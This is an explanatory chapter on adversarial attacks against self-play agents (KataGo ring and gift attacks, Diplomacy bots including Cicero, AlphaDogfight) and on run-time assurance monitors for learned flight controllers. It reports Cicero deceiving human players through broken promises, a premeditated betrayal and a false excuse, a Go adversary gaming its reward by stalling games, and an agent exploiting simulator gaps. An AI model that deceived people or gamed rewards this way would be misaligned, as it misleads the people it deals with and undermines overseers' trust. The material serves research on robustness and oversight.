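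The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. A modest amount of search stopped the attack, as did a patch that prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result.

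The patch also created a weakness. In some positions, known as seki, whichever side plays first loses its stones, so passing is correct. The patched program couldn't pass, and another adversary learned to set up these positions. That adversary lost to the unpatched version.

### The ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the audit against the patched KataGo. The new adversary worked against the unpatched version too, at every search budget they tried:

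| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The true rate for the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few users could defend themselves by searching even more. The adversary used only 600 visits.

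Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this as 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%. A version from about halfway through training won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. Even fairly inexperienced players would see that KataGo could save its stones by capturing the small group in the middle. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape, and loses a large part of the board.

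In these losses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers it only one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on this estimate would raise an alert too late to save the game.

Wu hypothesizes that the network adds up liberties by passing information along a group. In a ring, that information would circulate and the network would count the same liberties repeatedly, making the group look much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found some support for a problem specific to rings. When they changed a stone or two to break the ring without changing the right moves, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, as did a few parts of the network's internal activity. This doesn't establish that the network is double-counting.

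More search helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made the decisive mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. However, adversaries trained against deeper search set traps that take more moves to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Other programs and human players

The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

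Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the online server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. Others later used the attack against several top programs. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target, and can find the weakness in a public program before using it on a private one.

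The adversary is a poor Go player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 public games on KGS, and an amateur on the team beat it as both Black and White. This completes the loop the researchers were looking for, in which the adversary beats a superhuman program, the program beats human amateurs, and a human amateur beats the adversary.

### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 400 test games against a version of KataGo that used search. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a ring but placing it differently.

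Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, the researchers trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and one theory was that this design caused the errors about large rings.

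All three remained vulnerable:

| Defence | Adversary | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
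| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last figure is so high because the vision transformer had only a short training run, and most of the adversary's compute came from the original attack on KataGo.

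*Beyond the Board* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a new attack called the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then tries to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, and a group of the adversary's stones that seemed dead survives. The attack works even though KataGo's network receives the list of moves that the rule forbids.

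The adversary also found a shortcut in training, which was to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the training program would score the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it could win by stalling in a position that it would lose if play continued, so they counted such games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than any normal defeat, which eliminated these games. Because an adversary is also a reinforcement-learning agent, an auditor has to check how it wins.

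### What failed to generalise

KataGo learned to defend against particular rings, but not against rings in general. When Wu added positions from the gift attack and the 65% ring attack to the training, the attacks' win rates fell to 0% and 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an existing adversary for another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new KataGo, and it won 75% of its games with the larger ring. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt at copying the larger ring.

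The rounds of attack and defence had the same result. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had just faced, usually more than 95% of the time when it searched enough. The next adversary changed the size of the ring, its position or the shape of the stones inside. A person who knows how to stop one ring attack can almost certainly stop these variations too. Over nine rounds, the adversaries' training used 18 times as much compute as KataGo's, which limited how many variations KataGo could learn from.

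The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never encountered it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same habits gives an agent little reason to explore ring positions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which a hybrid of the two network designs handled a set of ring positions better than a similarly sized convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

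### What a successful attack proves

Like the opponents that Timbers and colleagues trained, a successful adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let the players take each colour equally often, so that the value of the game is 0. If the adversary wins a share w of its games, then

exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

A 97.3% win rate gives a bound of about 0.95 out of a possible 1, and a 72% win rate gives 0.44. Each bound applies only to KataGo at the search budget tested, because changing the budget changes the policy.

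This formula shows nothing when the win rate is below 50%, because a copy of the target would do better. The ninth-round adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits is still worrying, because the adversary used a strategy that would lose badly to a competent player. The target must therefore still have a serious blind spot.

A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Tseng and colleagues trained two separate adversaries against the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, these adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games and had stopped improving. The ninth-round adversary won 59% against the same version with the same search budget. An auditor who had seen only the two failed attacks might have wrongly concluded that enough search made the program safe.

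Longer training might have changed these results. The original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before abruptly finding a strategy that worked against deep search. Starting conditions also seem to matter, because an adversary that began as a copy of KataGo showed no improvement over 50 million training steps. Researchers can't yet predict which attempts will succeed.

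Playing more test games against known adversaries doesn't rule out a new one that wins. The original adversary lost 400 games in a row to the improved KataGo, which puts its true win rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, but that limit doesn't apply to adversaries nobody had trained yet. An auditor who finds no weakness should therefore report how many adversaries they trained, how they initialized them, how much compute they used and how much search the target had.

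That record also helps to compare defences, because a good defence may increase the compute an attack needs without making attacks impossible. Tseng and colleagues measure a defence by the least compute needed to train an adversary that reaches a given win rate. Nobody can measure this minimum directly, since a method that uses less compute might exist, but every successful attack sets an upper limit on it. By this measure, the defences helped somewhat, at least against deep search, but attacks still took little compute relative to training the target.

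### Are the positions too artificial to matter?

Large rings are very rare in normal Go, so KataGo's mistakes with them arguably reveal little about its ability, just as a chess player's confusion over a nonsensical arrangement of pieces would reveal little about theirs. This is mostly right for someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games.

Some published weaknesses depend on positions that would never arise. In one related attack, researchers made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, but the resulting game history implied that KataGo had chosen a strange move itself. Wang and colleagues built an artificial board on which Black has a simple winning plan. KataGo played both sides and lost 40% of the games as Black. Neither result shows that an opponent could bring about the position in a real game.

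The ring adversary starts from an empty board and uses only legal moves to get KataGo to place the stones that form the ring. If an opponent can do this in nearly every game, it doesn't matter how often rings appear in ordinary games. The objection that rings are rare therefore fails wherever an opponent wants to win and can try repeatedly, which is the normal situation in security.

Constructed positions can still help find weaknesses with little compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that discusses the KataGo attack, presents a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations where an agent fails and keeps a varied collection of them. It is fast because it does not train an adversary. An auditor would then have to check whether an opponent could steer the agent into these situations.

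Once people know about a weakness, they can sometimes write code to handle it. KataGo has hand-written code to help with ladders, a beginner's tactic that Go networks often misread because the outcome can depend on stones far away. A similar check for rings might work, but it wouldn't have helped before anyone knew rings were a problem, and it wouldn't stop the gift attack.

### AlphaStar's league

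DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, used adversaries during training instead of waiting until the end. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, and DeepMind trained a group of agents for each. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the three roles in this league:

- The main agent, which DeepMind intended to deploy, played against itself and all the other agents in the league, including saved older versions.
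- A main exploiter played only against current and earlier versions of the main agent, to find their weaknesses.
- A league exploiter played against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members shared.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a main exploiter joined the pool of opponents once it won often enough or reached a set amount of training. The main agent could then practise against it. DeepMind reset that exploiter to a policy copied from human games and trained it again, which encouraged it to find a different strategy. DeepMind never reset the main agent. This process made training considerably more expensive.

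*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II agent trained in a league, questions whether DeepMind used its compute well. Its analysis of AlphaStar's results found that the main exploiters could rarely keep up with the main agent as training went on. This might mean that the main agent had few weaknesses left, or that the exploiters, which kept restarting against an increasingly strong opponent, didn't have enough time to find them. TStarBot-X's own league let exploiters continue from earlier exploiters, and they stayed competitive.

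An adversary has a better chance of finding a weakness in an audit after training, because the main agent no longer changes. The auditor can begin with an easy version of the agent, choose a different starting point and continue for as long as the budget allows. But an audit only finds a weakness, whereas a league can also train the main agent to correct it. A league's exploiters provide weaker evidence of safety, since the main agent has already practised against them. Variety also matters. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language-model attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

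The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go resembled a small league with one exploiter at a time. By the end, KataGo could beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, including the original one. A team that tested it only on those adversaries would probably have approved it, but the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits had trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions. A league could well produce a stronger agent than KataGo's self-play did, but its developers would still need to freeze the final version and train new adversaries against it.

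## Diplomacy: keeping self-play close to human play

The Go adversaries beat KataGo by creating positions it had rarely seen in self-play. In the board game Diplomacy, people playing normally can beat a self-play agent in the same way, because the agent needs allies and has learned to cooperate only with copies of itself.

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, of which 34 are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and wins by controlling 18 centres. If the game ends in a draw, a common rule scores each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh, or about 14.3%.

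Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. An attack on a defended location needs support to succeed, so players form alliances, but only one of them can win outright. In the standard game, they negotiate in private before each turn and are free to break their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their orders.

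### Why self-play learns the wrong conventions

An equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a game with seven players. There can be many equilibria, and a policy from one may do badly among players who follow another.

Suppose two allies want to attack a third player. Either ally could attack while the other supports, and both plans work equally well. But a support order counts only if it matches the move the ally makes. If both allies attack, or both support, the plan fails. Copies of one agent will settle on one of the two plans, and nothing in self-play favours the plan that people would choose.

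Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without any human games. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, averaging a score of 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was still exploitable, and an opponent trained against it won 90.5% of games. In the seven-player game, they placed one agent among six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

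| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below the 14.3% expected of an equal player, but SearchBot did far worse when the arrangement was reversed, so DORA wasn't simply weak. The two DORA runs differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly among copies of the other, apparently because they had learned incompatible ways to cooperate.

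Starting from human games helped a great deal but didn't keep the agent close to human play. To get the 36.3% result, the researchers had to stop training early and prevent self-play from changing the network that proposed moves. Even then, the agent predicted only 37.8% of human moves, compared with 29.1% for DORA. In later experiments at Meta, agents without any continuing pull towards human play moved further from it as training went on.

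### A penalty for leaving the anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, supplied such a pull with a method called piKL. It starts with an anchor policy τ, a network trained to imitate human games. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

expected utility − λ × D(π‖τ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

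D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The sum runs over the actions a. D is zero when the two policies are identical, and λ sets the penalty per unit of D.

The best policy has a simple form. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so u(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be equal for all actions, where u(a) is the utility of action a. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

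and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. People usually choose the worst action here. With λ = 1, the three products are 0.7, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to 1.983, which gives the third row of the table:

| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected utility | KL divergence |
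|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anchor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| λ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| λ = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

In Diplomacy, the utility of an action depends on what the other six players do, so piKL has to work out everyone's policy together. In outline, each turn goes like this:

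1. The program samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation network.
2. A second network estimates how well each player would stand after a given combination of actions.
3. For each player, the program computes the average value of every candidate action against the others' choices so far, and puts these values into the formula to get a new policy.
4. It repeats step 3 many times and uses the average of the resulting policies, much as fictitious play does.

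Jacob and colleagues prove that the average policy's divergence from the anchor eventually falls to at most D*/λ, where D* is an upper bound on the reward. In the example, D* is 2, so the limit is 0.2 for λ = 10. For λ = 0.1 the limit is 20, which rules nothing out because no policy over these three actions can diverge by more than about 2.3.

Some penalty for departing from human play improved results in Diplomacy, where an agent depends on allies and gains from being easy to cooperate with. The useful values of λ are small because a win is worth only 1. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders better.

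KataGo's search has a related bias towards moves to which its network gives a high probability. When Jacob and colleagues ran a similar search with a network trained on human games, the search predicted human moves in chess and Go better than the network alone did, and won more than 85% of games against it.

### What the penalty does not prevent

The penalty discourages unusual actions but doesn't forbid them. If the agent always plays an action that people choose with probability p, the penalty is λ × ln(1/p). For an action that people choose once in a thousand times, that is 6.9λ, or 0.69 if λ is 0.1. If the action gains more than that over imitating people, the agent is better off playing it. A hard limit, like those used in network defence, would block the action however much it gained.

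The formula multiplies each action's exponential by its anchor probability, so it permanently excludes only actions with an anchor probability of exactly zero, even if one of them is by far the best available. Neural networks rarely give an exact zero, but sampling 30 candidates also excludes every action outside the sample. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues show a two-player position in which France looks strong, but exactly two of Austria's possible actions would dislodge a crucial unit. Random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. A network trained on human games should do better, but only if people have found such moves.

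DORA used a form of double oracle to search for actions missing from its candidates. It changed a few neighbouring orders in a promising action and added the new version to the candidates if that version did better against the current equilibrium. An anchored agent could do this too, but each action it adds weakens the restriction to human play.

The anchor also carries over human faults, because the agent incurs little penalty for copying any blunder, bluff or broken promise that is common in human games. Like the anomaly detectors in the hide-and-seek case, the penalty measures how unusual an action is, not whether it does harm, so it can also suppress good play, as in the grid game Rocks and Diamonds.

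### Diplodocus: anchored self-play against people

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty only when the agent was choosing a move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also applied it throughout self-play training, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, so that some simulated players played much like the imitation network and others mostly pursued points.

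After the first turn, Diplodocus predicts the other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, the penalty for an action that people choose once in a thousand times is only 0.0007 of a win, so it hardly restricts the agent's final choice. The penalty mainly keeps the agent's predictions of the other six players, and its estimates of who is winning, close to what happens in human games.

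The test was a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (more penalty in training) | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (less penalty in training) | 26% | 3 |
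| BRBot (best response to the imitation network) | 23% | 6 |
| DORA (no human games) | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors were three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

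### Cicero and the price of a promise

Cicero, which Meta also introduced in 2022, plays the full game, including negotiation in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes its three main parts. A planner based on piKL chooses moves, a language model trained on human Diplomacy messages writes to the other players, and a set of filters discards bad messages.

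The planner controls the language model through what the researchers call an intent, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. The anchor policy also takes the conversation into account, so if Cicero has agreed to withdraw a fleet, the anchor gives a high probability to withdrawing it. For its own move, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

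u(a) + λ × ln τ(a)

with λ = 0.003. Suppose the anchor gives a 90% probability to keeping a promise and 1% to breaking it in a particular way. The difference in the second term is 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. If utility is measured in wins, Cicero will break the promise whenever doing so is worth more than 1.35% of a win.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

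### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's page about Cicero presented honesty as one of its strengths as a player of Diplomacy, a game in which people often lie. To label messages with intents, the researchers used a model trained only on human play that they judged truthful, and they tied Cicero's own messages to the move it planned for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, wrote that it would never intentionally backstab, though it sometimes changed its mind.

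Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

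Meta did not contest these deceptions when the news agency AFP asked about them. It replied that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in products (Ahmed, 2024, *AI systems are already deceiving us*). Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero, as saying that the team filtered out the most extreme deception but that the bot would sometimes strategically leave out information.

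Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated, because Cicero made its promise to England after it had agreed on the attack with Germany. Cicero's design allows two other explanations. Its plan may have changed between messages, so that each message was true when Cicero sent it. Or the language model may have written a message that contradicted the plan, and the filter may have missed it, since in tests it caught only 65% of such messages. The LessWrong forum post *we need to talk about cicero* rejects the first explanation as a defence, because a rule that lets an agent change its plan after every message puts almost no limit on what it can do to the other player.

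That objection is right about the rule, whatever happened in the North Sea. Cicero's honesty constraint covered only the current turn. For later turns, a model that imitated people generated the intent behind each message, so a promise about next year didn't have to match what the planner would do. The constraint also didn't cover statements unrelated to moves, such as the one about the girlfriend. Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, which tends to suppress honest warnings of an attack. Cicero could mislead England's player in these ways without intending to deceive, and the player would lose the same territory as if it had intended to.

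*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive based on what it led other players to accept, not on what Meta intended. The paper adds that a review before the project began would not have flagged Cicero, because deception was neither the goal nor an expected result.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often Cicero misled people, using 24 new games between Cicero and people who knew they were facing a bot. It used a program to extract promised moves from messages, then compared them with the orders players gave. Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to one another in 1.5%. Yet people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

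Cicero may therefore have been more reliable than a typical human player, but this evidence is fairly weak. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed general promises of alliance, the kind Cicero's design did least to enforce. It also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments.

It is also unclear how much deception contributed to Cicero's wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied what some of the copies could say. Replacing those copies' messages with random ones from old games made little difference to how many supply centres they won. People may respond to messages differently than Cicero does, and Park and colleagues believe that deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game.

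Transcripts can't show whether Cicero intended to attack England when it promised to help. Logging its planned move each time it sent a message would show whether the message matched the plan. This seems practical, since Wongkamjan and colleagues logged some of Cicero's planned moves to measure persuasion. The logs would distinguish messages that were false when sent, which need a better filter, from later changes of plan, which need a rule about keeping promises.

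## Air combat: a safety system that can overrule the learned pilot

A log of Cicero's plans would help people judge a broken promise after the game, but in an aircraft, a record of a bad decision may come too late to help anyone. Engineers therefore want a system that can take the controls from a learned pilot in flight. A 2020 competition between simulated fighter jets shows why such a pilot needs limits.

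### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn dogfighting, which is close-range combat between fighter aircraft. Eight teams competed in a simulator built at Johns Hopkins University, and each fight pitted one simulated F-16 against another (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022).

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who developed Lockheed Martin's entry, give the rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

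(3,000 − d) / 2,500

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Closer than that, the gun did nothing. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw after 300 seconds. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft.

The winning agent, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said the company trained Falco in a league similar to AlphaStar's. The league had 100 different agents, according to Tech Monitor. The reward depended mainly on the distance to the opponent and how closely the aircraft's nose pointed at it. The version Heron submitted had 31 years of simulated flying time.

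Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors but never got a valid shot at Falco. Lockheed's agent, which had trained against itself and 30 other opponents, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, so the result didn't depend on anything peculiar to Heron's training.

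### Why head-on attacks paid

Falco usually flew straight at its opponent while firing, then turned away at the last moment. Some passes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Darcey said nobody programmed this tactic. He thinks the agents in the league became so good at conventional manoeuvres that they could rarely get behind one another, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that opened with a head-on shot won more often, and Heron kept the winners.

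Human pilots don't practise this attack. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander explains that training rules prohibit gun attacks from the front because the aircraft could easily collide. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, normally requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. It also sets a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet for unrestricted manoeuvring, whereas the simulator's minimum was 1,000 feet.

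The simulator left out most of what makes the attack dangerous. Pope and colleagues list gun damage, the altitude floor and the time limit as the ways a fight could end, but not a collision, so a near miss had no consequences for the agent. The agent also did not risk flying through the debris of an aircraft it had just destroyed, which can wreck a real jet's engine. It had perfect information about its target, while a human pilot has about three seconds in a head-on pass to track the other aircraft, aim and shoot.

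The damage formula also rewarded getting very close. If two aircraft approach at a constant speed and one keeps its aim, that aircraft does 23% less damage by breaking off at 800 feet than by continuing to 500. Lockheed's agent tended to break off at about 800 feet. In the final, it hit Falco slightly more often than Falco hit it, but from further away, so its hits did less damage. Pope and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to break off there because they had trained it with aircraft that had ten times the normal health. The extra health was meant to give the agent more practice within gun range, but it apparently taught the agent to prepare for the next pass instead of finishing the fight.

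DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, acknowledged that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", as The Next Web (2020) reports. The head-on attack is less clearly an exploit than box surfing in hide-and-seek, because a real gun can hit an oncoming aircraft. But the simulator made the attack much safer and easier than in reality. Adding collisions and sensor errors to the simulator would show how much of Falco's advantage remained. Some probably would remain, since Darcey says that Falco also got behind opponents who avoided the head-on pass.

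Darcey also warned that in a fight between pairs, Falco might act as if its human wingman would attack head-on too, and respond badly when the wingman did something else. DORA had a similar problem in Diplomacy.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put learned pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The first flights were at Edwards Air Force Base in California in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

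The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and only then tried nose-to-nose engagements. In these, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*. The Air Force did not say who won.

AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A never needed to take over. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to establish that interventions would be rare. Even if every flight had the same chance of needing one, zero interventions in 21 flights would be compatible with a chance as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

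The system also changed over the course of the 21 flights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. That total doesn't show how often the team changed the software or how much of the change was in the agents. Still, the system that flew against the F-16 in September must have differed considerably from the one that first flew in December.

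The AI pilots obeyed all the training rules, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the 2020 agent had not yet been trained to follow them, which suggests that the later agents learned the rules, perhaps through penalties in the reward. If so, the penalties only discouraged violations, as the one in Diplomacy did. A firm limit would need a separate program that blocks forbidden manoeuvres.

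It is also unclear how much the flights reveal about self-play. Falco learned through self-play, but the Air Force describes the agents that flew as machine-learning agents, a term that also covers agents trained in other ways.

Even a frozen policy can behave differently on another computer. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about a millionth. Over thousands of control decisions, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The researchers dealt with this by truncating the inputs and outputs to a fixed number of decimal places. An audit of an agent in a simulator may therefore not apply exactly to the same agent in an aircraft.

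### How run-time assurance works

The Air Force had long kept machine learning out of flight control because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Run-time assurance addresses this by putting a checked monitor and a simple backup controller around the learned controller, so engineers don't have to prove that the neural network always behaves well.

Pilots already accept something similar. The Navy commander points out that the F/A-18's flight control system rejects commands that could send the aircraft out of control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial, explains that the method works the same way whether the commands come from a person, a conventional autopilot or a learned agent.

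The basic version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a moment later if it carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the aircraft within every limit from that predicted state.
4. If it could, the aircraft carries out the learned controller's command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

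*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) writes the switching rule as

command = learned command, if the predicted state is in C
command = backup command, otherwise

where C is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Engineers can work out C in advance as a formula. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's escape from each predicted state while the aircraft is flying, which avoids the need for a formula but takes more computing.

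If the aircraft starts in C, the learned controller can only move it to another state in C. The aircraft therefore always has an escape, as long as the predictions are right and the backup works. A shield applies a similar idea to agents that choose from a list of separate actions, such as network defenders.

### A worked example

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet and is descending at 500 feet per second. Its backup controller levels the wings and pulls up. This takes one second to have any effect, and then accelerates the aircraft upward at a steady 100 feet per second squared, about three times gravity.

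If v is the rate of descent, t is the delay and a is the acceleration, the aircraft loses

vt + v²/(2a)

feet before it stops descending. That is 500 feet during the delay and 1,250 feet during the pull-up, so the backup must take over by 6,750 feet. A monitor that waited until the aircraft reached the floor would let it drop to 3,250 feet.

Now suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, so the aircraft descends 50 feet between checks. At 6,820 feet, the monitor predicts that the learned controller's command will take the aircraft to 6,770 feet. The backup could still recover from there, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, it predicts 6,720 feet, which is too low, so the backup takes over at 6,770 feet and the aircraft levels out at 5,020.

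The rate of descent matters a great deal because the second term contains its square:

| Rate of descent | Height lost in the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest safe altitude for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ft/s | 250 ft | 313 ft | 5,563 ft |
| 500 ft/s | 500 ft | 1,250 ft | 6,750 ft |
| 750 ft/s | 750 ft | 2,813 ft | 8,563 ft |

The delay matters too. If the backup took two seconds to respond instead of one, the aircraft in the example would reach 4,520 feet.

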